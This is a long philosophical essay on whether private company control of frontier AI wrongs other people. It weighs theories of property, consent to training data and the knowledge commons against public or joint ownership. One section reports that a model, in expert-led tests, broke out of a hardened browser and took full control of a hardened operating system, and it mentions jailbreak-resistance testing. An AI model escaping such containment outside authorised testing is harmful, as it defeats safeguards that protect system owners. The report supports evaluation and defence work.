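# Does private control of powerful AI wrong other people? How to judge it against joint and public control

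## Who controls frontier AI, and what it is to wrong someone

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. These programs write, reason, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build and own them. Private control is each company's legal power to decide how to build its system, who may use it and who gets the income. Critics hold that this control is unjust to people outside the companies. Defenders answer that those who make a thing may decide what happens to it, and that making it mostly benefits everyone else. The dispute is partly about facts about AI and partly about when one party's ownership of something gives other people a legitimate complaint, which is an old problem in the philosophy of property.

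### The companies and who controls them

The leading models are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. xAI's Grok and Meta's models compete with them. In most of these companies, control is distributed very differently from share ownership.

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a social purpose as well as profit. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and Microsoft held slightly more, so the foundation was entitled to only a minority of the profit despite choosing the board. OpenAI's shares do not yet trade on an exchange, so investors set its value in private funding rounds.

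Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It gave the power to choose most of its directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The first trades, at $111.50, implied about $2 trillion, and the price then slipped to around $99, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly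 $150 billion at the offer price. Outside investors and staff own the rest.

The Korea Times calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if we exclude companies that also have other businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded for two decades. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half the votes with a much smaller part of the stock because each of their shares carries ten votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through the same kind of shares. SpaceX owns xAI, and Elon Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes. The share prices of these three companies also reflect businesses such as search, advertising, rockets and satellites, so they are a poor guide to what the companies' AI models are worth.

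So a foundation, a trust and a few founders have final authority, at least on paper. How far the foundation and the trust restrain their companies in practice is a separate question.

### The separate rights inside ownership

Philosophers and lawyers usually treat ownership as a bundle of rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* lists the contents of a strong version: rights to control the use of a thing and to transfer it, immunity from losing those rights without consent, compensation when others use the thing without permission, and the right to enforce these claims. The list is for people's ownership of themselves, and the entry notes that legal systems recognise many kinds of ownership made up of different rights. Five rights matter most for an AI model.

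- The right to exclude is the power to keep others away from the model. Companies exercise it by keeping the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, on servers they control. A state can hold part of this right without owning a single share, for instance through export controls.
- The right to use the model can belong to customers, who hold a limited version of it under contract.
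- The right to decide on changes covers retraining the model, restricting it and withdrawing it. It lies with the managers and, behind them, with whoever appoints the board.
- The right to the income belongs to shareholders, including shareholders who have no vote.
- The right to sell comes in two forms. The company can sell or license the model, and shareholders can sell their shares. A government with a national-security veto may be able to stop a sale it dislikes.

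A company can also give one of these rights away to everybody. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, under a licence that lets anyone copy and alter them, it lost the power to stop people from using that model. It could still charge for running R1 on its own computers.

The division matters because a remedy may transfer one right without the others. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake (Kalash 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Kalash favours public stakes of this kind on condition that they stay passive. A public wealth fund, which is a state-run fund that holds company shares and spends or pays out the returns for citizens, would own them. Its votes would be capped or suspended, and it would have no say over what a model may tell its users. Citizens would share in the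 income but have no more power over the model than before. This might satisfy someone who objects that a few people are getting very rich, but it would not address the objection that a few people make the decisions.

Amodei's message after the listing concerned the right over changes. He wrote that Anthropic would set its own pace for training and releasing its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (quoted in Hindustan Times). He was telling new shareholders and governments that neither buying shares in the company nor regulating its industry would give them control over its release schedule.

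### A case: who may use Astra's cyber capabilities

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model. The term comes from its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that the company wrote for itself and first published in December 2023, which ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

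OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra was the first model the company had judged to meet the threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and, separately, had gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It now gave a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber capabilities and said that other defenders would get access later through Daybreak Blue. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for approved security organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* describes its two tiers: Blue gives access to general models for defensive work, and Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially to find and test exploits.

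The general release followed on 3 September. Organisations in Daybreak got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI was mainly exercising two of the five rights. It excluded most people from part of what the model can do, and it used its right over changes to train the model to refuse more requests. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI kept the right to use the model and lent some of it to the testers. The rights to income and sale were barely involved.

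The restriction burdened people who had done nothing wrong. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI acknowledged it would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair weaknesses in their own systems. The safeguards could also halt long tasks that had nothing to do with security. But if the restriction works, it benefits all the people whose systems an attacker might have broken into with Astra's help, though they never asked for it and most have never heard of it.

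OpenAI has since widened access on its own terms. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it trained for authorised security research and also rated Critical. The model went first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, with the rest of that tier to follow over the coming weeks, and OpenAI extended early Astra access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers (Riley 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI's researchers used the new model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also reported 304 critical findings, with proposed repairs, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). Most of these counts come from OpenAI, though Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the Firefox flaws. People without access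 to the model can therefore benefit from what others do with it. Google and Anthropic also screen applicants for their strongest cyber tools, so a researcher whom OpenAI turns down can apply to them instead, under their rules.

The defenders OpenAI kept out lost the chance to use something valuable. Whether OpenAI wronged them depends on whether it owed them that chance, which we can't determine from the record of who got access and when.

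### Harm, wrong and injustice

To harm people is to make them worse off than they would be in some alternative situation. To wrong someone is to breach a duty owed to that person, whether or not they end up worse off. A distribution is unjust when the shares people hold fail some standard of fairness, and on some views this can happen even if nobody has mistreated anyone. Each of the three can occur alone, but they often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse in argument.

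Suppose a second bakery opens in a village, sells better bread and takes half of the first baker's customers. The first baker is harmed, but the newcomer has not wronged her, because he had no duty to shield her from competition. If the two now earn about the same, the result need not be unfair either.

A hospital clerk opens a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity, learns nothing he can use and tells no one. He has wronged her, even though she is no worse off and nobody's share of anything has changed.

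Two groups settle two islands that have no contact with each other. One island turns out to have deep soil and the other almost none. No one on the rich island has harmed the poor islanders or broken a duty to them, yet many egalitarians would call it unjust that some people have so much less through bad luck. Libertarians would mostly disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they generally believe people are entitled to whatever they acquired by legitimate steps, and reject theories based only on how holdings end up distributed. A critic of private control who relies on inequality alone will therefore persuade only people who already accept that outcomes can be unjust in themselves.

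Writing about the European Union in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) denies that the concentration of AI in a few firms in itself violates human rights. He distinguishes a risk to the enjoyment of a right from a violation established in law. He worries about what he calls private governance, where a firm's contracts and technical choices work like rules that the people under them cannot negotiate. He thinks the danger is greatest when four conditions coincide, none of which is a financial loss: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available.

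In *The Problem of Property*, Widerquist objects more broadly to highly unequal property in general. He argues that a system that gives one group control of resources everyone needs forces the rest to work for that group. It also requires people who own nothing to respect the owners' property, though they have none for the owners to respect in return. On this kind of view, a person could have a grievance against owners even while growing richer. The argument has much less force against ownership of something people can easily do without, so its force against private control of frontier AI depends largely on whether frontier AI is, or will become, a resource that everyone needs.

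### Who must agree before anyone uses it

People who propose replacing private control often speak of AI "belonging to everyone", a phrase that covers at least three arrangements. These differ in whose agreement a person needs before using the AI.

Under common use, nobody controls the thing, because everyone may use it and no one may exclude anyone else. A published theorem is like this. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 nearly are too, although running them takes a computer that somebody owns.

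Under joint ownership, any use of the thing owned requires the consent of every owner, so each owner has a veto. Two heirs who may sell a house only if both sign are joint owners in this sense. The same requirement is far harder to meet with billions of owners.

Under public ownership, a user needs the agreement of the state, which holds the property for its citizens and decides by its own procedures. Citizens who are outvoted are still subject to the decision, and foreigners have no vote. Widerquist treats the position of the outvoted as the central difficulty of any property system. He argues that the majority must get its way, since people cannot in practice all agree or all live apart, but that it then has a responsibility to impose as little as it can on those who dissent.

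Private control gives a fourth answer, that the user needs only the company's agreement. By the same test, a public stake without votes is not public ownership, because the state would collect its share of the profit but a security researcher who wanted Astra's full capabilities would still need OpenAI's agreement.

### The questions in order

A judgment on private control has to answer these questions, and each answer narrows the ones after it.

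1. Have the companies taken anything from others, either something that people owned or something that was open to all?
2. With what alternative should one compare people's present situation: a world without frontier AI, or one in which somebody else controls it?
3. Against that alternative, what has each person gained or lost materially?
4. Can a company's power over people wrong them even if they are no poorer?
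5. Do the companies wrong people by exposing them to risks they have not accepted?
6. Would joint ownership, with a veto for everyone, treat people better?
7. Would public ownership, or public votes inside the companies?
8. Could private control be acceptable if the companies owed the public payments or access?

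## Deciding whether anything has been taken from others

People who accuse AI companies of taking something usually make one of two complaints. An illustrator whose pictures went into a training set complains that a company used what was hers, and she needs to show that she owned the pictures and did not agree to the use. A politician who calls AI the product of humanity's shared knowledge complains that a company drew on something open to everyone and now charges for the result. His complaint is harder to establish because nobody owned the knowledge, so he has to show that other people lost something when the company used it. Both complaints, and the usual replies to them, go back to a seventeenth-century account of how people come to own things.

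### How labour makes property

In his *Second Treatise* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that God had given to mankind in common. The same question arises without God if nobody starts out with a better claim to the earth than anyone else. Locke's answer has four steps.

1. Each person owns himself, and nobody else has any right to him.
2. He therefore owns the labour of his body and the work of his hands.
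3. When he removes a thing from its natural state, he mixes his labour with it and so joins to it something that was already his.
4. Since nobody else has a right to that labour, nobody else has a right to the thing that now contains it, provided that he leaves "enough, and as good" for other people.

Locke denied that a person needs everyone else's consent to acquire property. He argued that a man who gathers acorns in a wood owns them, and would have starved if he had first needed the consent of all mankind. Nor must the owner do the labour himself, since Locke held that a master owns the turf his servant cuts. On this view, a company can own what its engineers build.

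The condition at the end of the fourth step is a proviso. Locke argues that meeting it leaves nobody with a complaint, because anyone who leaves as much as others can use "does as good as take nothing at all". For example, a man who takes a long drink from a river injures no one, because a whole river of the same water remains. Locke also limits waste by allowing a person to take only what he can use before it spoils. Anything beyond that belongs to others.

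Locke treated English village commons differently. The law left them open to the people of a parish, so he called them the parish's joint property and held that nobody could fence off a part without the other commoners' consent. He added that the remaining land would be worse for them than the whole had been.

Locke also argued that a farmer who encloses land adds to the common stock, since ten cultivated acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones. But that argument, like Nozick's better-known proviso, weighs later gains against a loss. We do not yet know whether there was a loss. To find out, we can ask two questions about each thing a developer uses. If it had an owner, did the owner consent? If it was open to all, can others still use it as well as before?

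### Works that somebody owns

Developers collect much of their training material with programs that download text and pictures from the public web. One widely used training set for image generators holds nearly five billion pictures with descriptions. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, defends the artists who call this practice stealing. The article is about image generators, but Goetze extends the conclusion to ChatGPT and any other system trained on people's creative work without permission.

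Goetze rejects several versions of the charge of theft. Scraping an image doesn't deprive its owner of the original, as robbing a gallery would. Plagiarism means taking credit for another's work, and although image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost whole, this is uncommon. They also imitate named artists' styles, but so do novice painters. Goetze argues instead that the theft is of labour, applying Locke's argument about property to art. Artists own their labour and mix it with things no one can own, such as language, stories and techniques, so they own the resulting works. A developer who trains on those works without permission is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain. The baker worked too, but he can't claim the cake because he had no right to the grain.

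One objection is that the artist loses nothing, unlike the farmer, who loses his grain. Another is that artists learn from one another's work all the time without asking, so if training is theft, most art is too.

Goetze answers the first objection by denying that theft requires a loss. Theft is wrong because it uses what belongs to someone else without consent, which treats that person as a mere means. The answer to the second is that consent can be tacit. Artists who put pictures online know that other people will study and borrow from them, and generally welcome it. But most artists had not heard of bulk collection for training until recently, so they had not tacitly agreed to it and developers needed explicit permission. In the same way, people who post personal details on a social network so that friends can find them have not agreed to let advertisers use those details.

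Much depends on whether a new use that no custom covers is permitted by default. Goetze follows Kai Spiekermann and colleagues, who hold that taking information from others is normally impermissible and give the example of secretly copying someone's notes. But notes are private, unlike a published picture. A defender of the companies can say that anyone may learn from published work in any manner until somebody shows a reason to forbid it. The artists have the stronger argument for work they posted before they could have known about training, since nobody tacitly accepts a use they could not foresee. This argument is weaker for work posted since then.

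Goetze also objects that image generators reduce artists' income. Locke's proviso does not apply directly, because the generators leave ideas and styles available to everyone, but Goetze argues that they still fail to leave enough for others because they produce pictures so quickly and cheaply that they end up "suffocating the competition". Artists lose commissions, and royalties would not bring those commissions back. This is a serious harm, but it doesn't show that anything was taken from them. The second baker in the village also drew customers away from a competitor without wronging anyone. Lost commissions add to the artists' grievance only if the developer had no right to use their works, so this objection depends on the argument about consent.

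*Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (Bozenhard 2026) examines what critics would have to prove to show that AI training is theft. They must identify a property right that training violates. Copyright may not be enough, because a trained model is widely thought to contain statistical patterns drawn from creators' works rather than copies of them. A right strong enough to forbid extracting patterns would also seem to forbid a student from learning to paint by looking at paintings. The challenge is to define a right that lets creators restrict AI training without restricting human learning.

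Bozenhard examines two arguments by the philosopher James McIntyre for treating AI training differently from human learning. The first gives creators a right as broad as a patent. A human learner's freedom of thought would usually outweigh that right, but a model has no such freedom. McIntyre doubts that creators have so broad a right and prefers a comparison with galleries, which may ban cameras and still admit visitors. A website's owner may likewise block the programs that collect training data and still admit readers. Bozenhard objects that this protects whoever owns the website. Few artists can bargain with a large platform or do without it, and Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. The objection also applies to tacit consent, since an artist who knows about the training and keeps posting may have nowhere else to show their work.

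Bozenhard's own proposal starts from what he calls inspirational responsibility. We can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer, blame a plagiarist, and ask either for reasons. An AI system can't answer for what it does with other people's work, and creative life depends on people who can. Bozenhard leaves open what property right might follow from this, which is a large gap if the charge is theft. He gives a reason for a society to treat human and machine learning differently, but he doesn't show that a particular illustrator has a claim against a particular company. It is also odd to look for answerability in the model when the people who chose its training data can give their reasons.

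The charge of theft, in the strict sense, is unproven. A weaker charge is better supported, that developers profited from using other people's works for a purpose the owners had not agreed to. If a developer got its copies of books from a pirate site, it also did wrong before training began.

### Knowledge that many can use at once

Nobody owns calculus, or the finding that smoking causes cancer. The works that explain them may have owners, but the knowledge itself is open to everyone, so the question is whether others can still use it after a company trains a model on it. They can, because, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, one person's use of knowledge leaves no less of it for everyone else. The analogy with land therefore fails. When a farmer fences a field, his neighbour's sheep can no longer graze there, and even a river can run dry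 if enough people drink from it, but a proof is just as available to mathematicians after a model has trained on it. The company restricts access only to the model, which did not exist until the company built it.

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) nevertheless compares the AI industry to the landowners who fenced the English commons between about 1600 and 1800. Most villagers lost their rights to graze animals, grow food and gather firewood there, and many ended up in factories. Williams grants that AI companies do not seize an existing resource in this way, and that on a narrow view the scientific commons remains untouched. Williams bases the comparison on two other claims.

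The first is that the companies turn common wealth into private gain. Williams cites Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel, who found that training material would be the largest cost of a major model if developers had to pay for the work of producing it. Williams infers that the material accounts for most of a model's value and that the companies' own work is incidental. The companies hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, while the people who wrote the material are receiving a sum in the low billions, most of it from a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors.

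The inference from cost to value is shaky. Anyone can download the large public collections of web text, yet very few organisations have made a frontier model from them, so the companies' own contribution must matter, even though there would be no model without the text. Locke thought that labour accounts for at least nine tenths of the value of useful things and that the ground supplies "almost worthless Materials". A developer can't use that argument, because its raw material is largely the product of other people's labour.

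The second claim concerns the practices that sustain the commons. Science, Wikipedia and free software all depend on people who contribute without direction from managers or market prices, which the legal scholar Yochai Benkler named commons-based peer production. They also need people to sort good contributions from bad, and AI tools have made bad ones very easy to produce. According to Williams, Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models, maintainers of free software receive large numbers of worthless proposed changes, and researchers counted more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

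This is the stronger part of the enclosure argument, because reviewers' time can run out. Any number of readers can use a theorem, but a reviewer who spends an evening on a fabricated paper can't spend it on a real one. But this loss has little to do with who controls the models. The people who submit the fabricated papers do the damage, using tools that developers supply. They could do the same with DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone may copy, or with a government-owned model. A company that controls access can at least cut off a customer who abuses it. Williams also acknowledges that AI has added important results to the commons, especially in mathematics.

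Villagers had definite legal rights in a parish common. Scientists have only a custom of openness, so the comparison with a parish common doesn't show that they had to consent to private use of the scientific commons. That custom has long let drug companies read published papers and make money from what they learn. Free-software licences are closer to the parish common. The best known allows anyone to use and change the code on condition that programs derived from it carry the same licence. Contributors under such terms can appeal to something like Locke's compact, though how copyright and licensing apply to trained models remains unsettled. Most of the common stock of knowledge carries no such terms.

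### Whether using the stock creates a debt

A company can owe something for using the stock of knowledge even if it leaves that stock intact. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this stock the global tree of knowledge and give two arguments that developers owe something in return for using it.

One argument is based on the history of science. Many generations have kept science going for a shared purpose, following a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism, under which people who draw on the pool of knowledge should add to it. A developer that draws on the pool has joined the practice and takes on this duty. It could usually fulfil the duty by publishing what it finds. If publishing would spread something dangerous, it could instead provide useful services or spend some of its proceeds on the education and health of people who will continue the work.

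The other argument concerns people alive now. Building a frontier model requires educated staff, laboratories, public data, electricity grids and worldwide trade, and almost everyone helps sustain some of these. People who contribute to a venture should get something back. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that companies already pay wages, taxes and suppliers, but they doubt that enough of this money reaches people such as rare-earth miners and the teachers of future engineers.

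The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made the standard objection in 1974, when he denied that people owe an enforceable debt for benefits they receive without asking. If the residents of a street plant trees, they can't bill everyone who walks in the shade. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike passers-by, deliberately gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make commercial products out of it. The public also paid for much of the system that produced the knowledge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that Nozick denied only enforceable debts, so a duty of fairness could remain even where nobody may compel payment.

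The reply does show that "unasked" is the wrong word. But deliberately using a free thing doesn't by itself create a debt. Few would say that an engineer who uses Newton's mechanics to design a profitable bridge owes anything for it beyond her taxes. So the argument depends on the norm of communalism, and on whether that norm binds everyone who uses science or only those who take part in it as scientists. If it binds every user, drug companies and chip makers owe the same kind of debt. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh could accept much of this, since their argument covers transformative technologies in general.

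It is also unclear who would be owed the debt. Sazonov (2024), in *The Entrepreneurial Theory of Ownership*, argues against the idea that the public should own all wealth because everyone's effort produced it. He concedes that one popular reply, that the contributors have already been paid, fails. A woman who has a house built pays the architect and the workers, but she never paid for her upbringing or for the inherited knowledge that made her productive. Yet the people who contributed to her house are not the same group as the public, since many of them are dead and a newborn on the other side of the world has contributed nothing.

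Sazonov objects to ownership by a national public, so his point that many contributors are foreigners doesn't count against Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who want everyone in the world to benefit. The newborn baby is a problem for them. They answer that no one could trace all the contributions, so spreading the benefits to everyone is the best practical way to ensure contributors get their due. For children, they rely on the argument from past generations. That is a sensible rule for sharing out a payment, but it doesn't show that each person who receives nothing has been wronged. Even if the debt is real, failing to repay a benefactor is different from taking something from him.

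### Chips, power and land

The analogy with land holds for physical inputs. A chip can't train one company's model while it is training another's, and a field under a data centre can't grow wheat. But companies buy chips from owners who agree to sell, rather than gathering them unowned like acorns. A university that has to pay more or wait longer because an AI company placed a huge order is in the same position as the first village baker, since it had no right to the chips at last year's price.

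Buying a resource doesn't always settle whether anything has been taken from others, because some resources have no private seller who can consent for everyone affected. If a data centre draws so heavily on a river or a shared grid that households get less, or pay more for the same supply, they lose the use of something they had been sharing and have the kind of complaint Locke would recognise. Compensating them or limiting the data centre's supply would usually resolve it. A company that reserved power or land only to keep it from rivals, and left it idle, would come close to what Locke condemned as waste.

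The proviso would also matter if a few companies bought so much of the chip supply that no newcomer could build a comparable system, because there would then not be as good left for others. Whether this happens depends on how fast the supply grows. Manufacturers can make more chips, unlike land, which is almost fixed in supply.

A more radical objection is that the sellers may not have rightfully owned the natural resources they sold. Thomas Paine held that the uncultivated earth belongs to everyone, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point to the modern philosophers Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne, who defend a global trust that would own natural resources. If they are right, AI companies owe everyone a payment for the minerals and land they use, as do car makers and farmers. The payment would depend on the resources' value and would give the public no say over the model.

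### Being first

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, while women and babies it could have saved died elsewhere. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device that he had invented independently. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh tell the story to show how much depends on the way people share an invention. It also shows that being first to invent something can take little from others. The Chamberlens left every other surgeon as free to invent forceps as before. If they wronged the women they could have helped, they did so by breaching a duty to help.

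Only one company can be first, so being first is scarce, as land is. But Locke's proviso concerns what the first arrival leaves for others, and several companies now sell frontier models, which suggests that a head start has not shut out competitors so far. It could if a company used its model to build a better one, and that one to build a better one still, until nobody could catch up. The company would have used only its own property, yet it would have left latecomers with nothing as good. They would have a complaint under the proviso, which applies even to gains made honestly.

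Defenders of the first comer have a bolder argument, due to the economist Israel Kirzner. His 1973 paper *Producer, Entrepreneur, and the Right to Property*, republished by Mises Daily, distinguishes two ideas of production. On the first, a product grows out of its inputs as fruit grows on a tree, and whoever owns an input can claim part of the product. On the second, the product exists only because somebody saw an opportunity and brought the inputs together, so that person created all of it and the suppliers merely provided services. As Econlib's *The Entrepreneurial Justice of the Market Process* explains, this act of discovery creates the economic value of the inputs as well as the product.

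Applied to AI, the argument would be that billions of web pages were open for years before anyone saw that a program could learn to write and reason from them. On this view, the people who saw it created the pages' value as training material, so they can't have taken that value from a common stock.

Kirzner did not commit himself to the second idea in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*, he used it in *Entrepreneurship, Entitlement, and Economic Justice* (1978) to deny that a finder must leave a fair share for others. The notes reject the argument but do not explain why.

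The economist Paul Samuelson gave one reason for doubt. A speculator who acts a few seconds before his rivals spares society a few seconds of waste but collects the whole profit. Kirzner replied that the gain is still the speculator's under a rule of finders, keepers, but allowed that a reader might reject the rule for this reason. When several companies are chasing the same discovery, the winner makes it arrive earlier, which is worth something, though much less than the discovery itself.

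In the form that Sazonov quotes, the rule also applies only to unowned objects, which it gives to the first person who discovers their value and takes possession of them. If I notice that my neighbour's barn would make a fine theatre, the barn is still hers. So developers can't use the rule to answer the authors, whose works already had owners and readers.

Recent work on the theory is mostly about natural resources. In *The entrepreneurial theory of ownership*, Sazonov (2025) argues that nobody can use a natural resource until someone has judged it useful, so whoever makes that judgment and claims the resource takes nothing that was available to others. Morozov (2026), in *Critique of the entrepreneurial theory of ownership*, objects that this argument relies on an unusually narrow sense of "use" and so does not answer the complaint that owners impose duties on everyone else without asking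 them. The objection depends on a right to interact with things unconsciously, and in *A brief note on Critique of the Entrepreneurial Theory of Ownership*, Sazonov (2026) replies that he doubts anyone has such a right. The outcome matters less for knowledge than for land, because a developer's ownership obliges other people to leave its model alone, but they may still use everything the model learned from.

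*A Critique of Kirzner's Finders-Keepers Defense of Profit* raises a different doubt about whether a firm that hires workers for wages is entitled to the profit. If the doubt is justified, the engineers have a complaint, but this would not give the public one.

A less theoretical defence appeared in July 2026, after the American senator Bernie Sanders wrote that AI was "built on our collective intelligence" and proposed that the government take half the shares of the largest AI companies. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* answered that "influence does not create ownership" and that "use does not equal debt". The first claim is correct. A novelist who grew up on other people's novels owns her own book, and the writers who influenced her have no right to control it. The second claim is too broad, because using something can create a debt if its owner did not agree to the use. Reason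 itself concedes that the industry's use of intellectual property invites scrutiny.

### Which of the takings survives

Of the complaints about what developers have already done, only the authors' is justified, and only in its weaker form, that developers used their work without permission. Companies have not taken the common stock of knowledge from anyone. Their purchases of chips, power and land, and their lead over latecomers, would count as taking from others if they left others without the means to build anything comparable, or if local people lost water or power they had been sharing.

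The authors' claim supports payment for past use and a power to withhold work from future training, but it does not obviously make them owners of the models. A builder who makes a cathedral entirely from other people's bricks owes them a great deal for the bricks, but the cathedral also contains his design and his masons' work. Goetze's example of a baker who forfeits the whole cake is a harsher precedent, and it is hard to apply when millions of authors each contributed a tiny share of the material.

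Not everyone can complain that companies trained AI on their work without asking. A fisherman who has never published any writing or pictures, for example, has no such complaint. Writers and artists whose work was used would object equally if a government laboratory had done the same. Their complaint therefore counts against how companies obtained their training material, but it gives no reason to prefer public control to private control.

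## Choosing the situation to compare with

To say whether private control of AI has made someone worse off, we have to choose a situation to compare with, which philosophers call the baseline. Locke's thirsty man drinks from a river and leaves as much as before for his neighbours, so we don't need to ask how they would have lived otherwise. But frontier AI changes prices, wages and the work people can get. A translator who loses her job but gains cheap medical advice may be better off than if nobody had built such systems, and worse off than if a public body ran them. People who agree on what has happened to her can still disagree about whether she has lost anything, because they use different baselines.

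### Nozick's proviso

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, keeps Locke's condition that enough and as good remain for others, but doubts Locke's theory that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. If I pour a can of tomato juice into the sea, he asks, do I come to own the sea, or have I wasted my juice? He focuses on whether taking an unowned thing worsens the situation of others. They always lose the freedom to use it, but that loss may be trivial, as when someone takes a grain of sand from a beach, or the new owner may use the thing in a way that makes up for the loss.

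Taken strictly, Locke's condition seems to rule out all permanent property. Suppose land runs out and a latecomer, Z, finds none left to claim. Y, who claimed the last plot, left Z worse off, so Y had no right to it. But then X, who claimed the plot before that, left Y with no plot he could rightfully claim. That made Y worse off, so X had no right to his plot either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first.

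Nozick blocks this chain of reasoning by separating two kinds of loss. Z can no longer claim land of his own, but he may still be able to use some land freely. A strong proviso counts both the lost chance to claim land and any lost use, unless something makes up for the lost chance, while a weaker proviso counts only lost use. If Z can still graze his sheep on open land, Y has met the weaker proviso and the chain never starts. Nozick assumes that any adequate theory of property will contain something like the weaker proviso. In his version, people do not gain permanent property in an unowned thing if this worsens the position of those who may no longer use it, unless they compensate those who lose out.

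In *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (1986) points out that Nozick's defence of capitalism needs that last clause. In a country where every field has an owner, people without land have lost both the free use of land and the chance to claim it. The owners' titles are valid only if the landless have received something worth at least as much. Nozick argues that they have, because private property raises output, lets people try new ideas without first persuading whoever controls everything, and gives unpopular people more than one possible employer.

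Nozick's baseline is how well the landless would have lived if land had stayed in common use. He admits that setting the baseline "needs more detailed investigation" than he can give it, but a few pages later he calls it so low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that only a catastrophe could push anyone below it.

This baseline is harder to picture for AI than for land, because Astra did not exist before OpenAI built it and so could not have stayed open to all. The knowledge that went into it was open, so the equivalent baseline is a world in which nobody makes a frontier model from that knowledge. Since training leaves the knowledge open, people keep most of what they would have had in that world, apart from any water or power they lose to data centres.

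### The water hole and the new drug

Nozick applies the proviso to water holes in a desert. Nobody may appropriate the only hole and charge what he likes, or claim one hole and buy up the rest to do the same. If there are several owners and every hole but one dries up, the remaining owner may not charge what he likes either, although the drought is not his fault, because the owner's title carries what Nozick calls the "historical shadow" of the proviso. The case would be different if the hole had survived because its owner took special precautions. Nozick expects free markets to produce almost no monopolies that violate the proviso, since buying up a scarce good drives up the price of what is left.

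A medical researcher, by contrast, makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can easily get, and will sell it only on his own terms. Patients may die without it. Nozick holds that the researcher has not worsened their situation, because his using the chemicals leaves enough for everyone else. Nozick compares him to the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation. The surgeon eats ordinary food to stay alive, and nobody thinks she takes anything from her patients by eating it.

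A frontier AI company is more like the researcher than like the owner of the water hole. On Nozick's view, OpenAI could keep Astra's cyber capabilities from a hospital's security staff, or ask a price the hospital can't pay, without breaching the proviso. Cohen, who rejects the proviso as too weak, accepts that the researcher meets even Locke's stricter condition. But he adds that the researcher, unlike the man who drinks from the river, could help others by giving them the drug. The researcher may therefore have a duty to help, as the Chamberlens may have had with their forceps.

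The company could become like the owner of the last water hole if other ways of meeting a need disappeared. Suppose hospitals stop training radiologists because one company's model reads scans better, and the company then raises its price tenfold. Patients have lost the radiologists they used to have and can't afford the model. Nozick's remark about drought suggests that the company's rights would then have limits, though a defender could reply that the company never appropriated the radiologists' services. The radiologists have no complaint under Nozick's proviso, however far their incomes fall, because he explicitly excludes the losses of a seller whose new competitor has appropriated materials to make the same product.

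Some philosophers deny that owning a new creation automatically leaves others with enough. *On water drinkers and magical springs* (2015) challenges the comparison between an author and someone who magically makes springs flow in the desert, and Binns argues that patents do not always meet Locke's conditions. Nozick himself gives one reason for doubt when he discusses people who would have made the same invention later.

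### How soon others would have made the discovery

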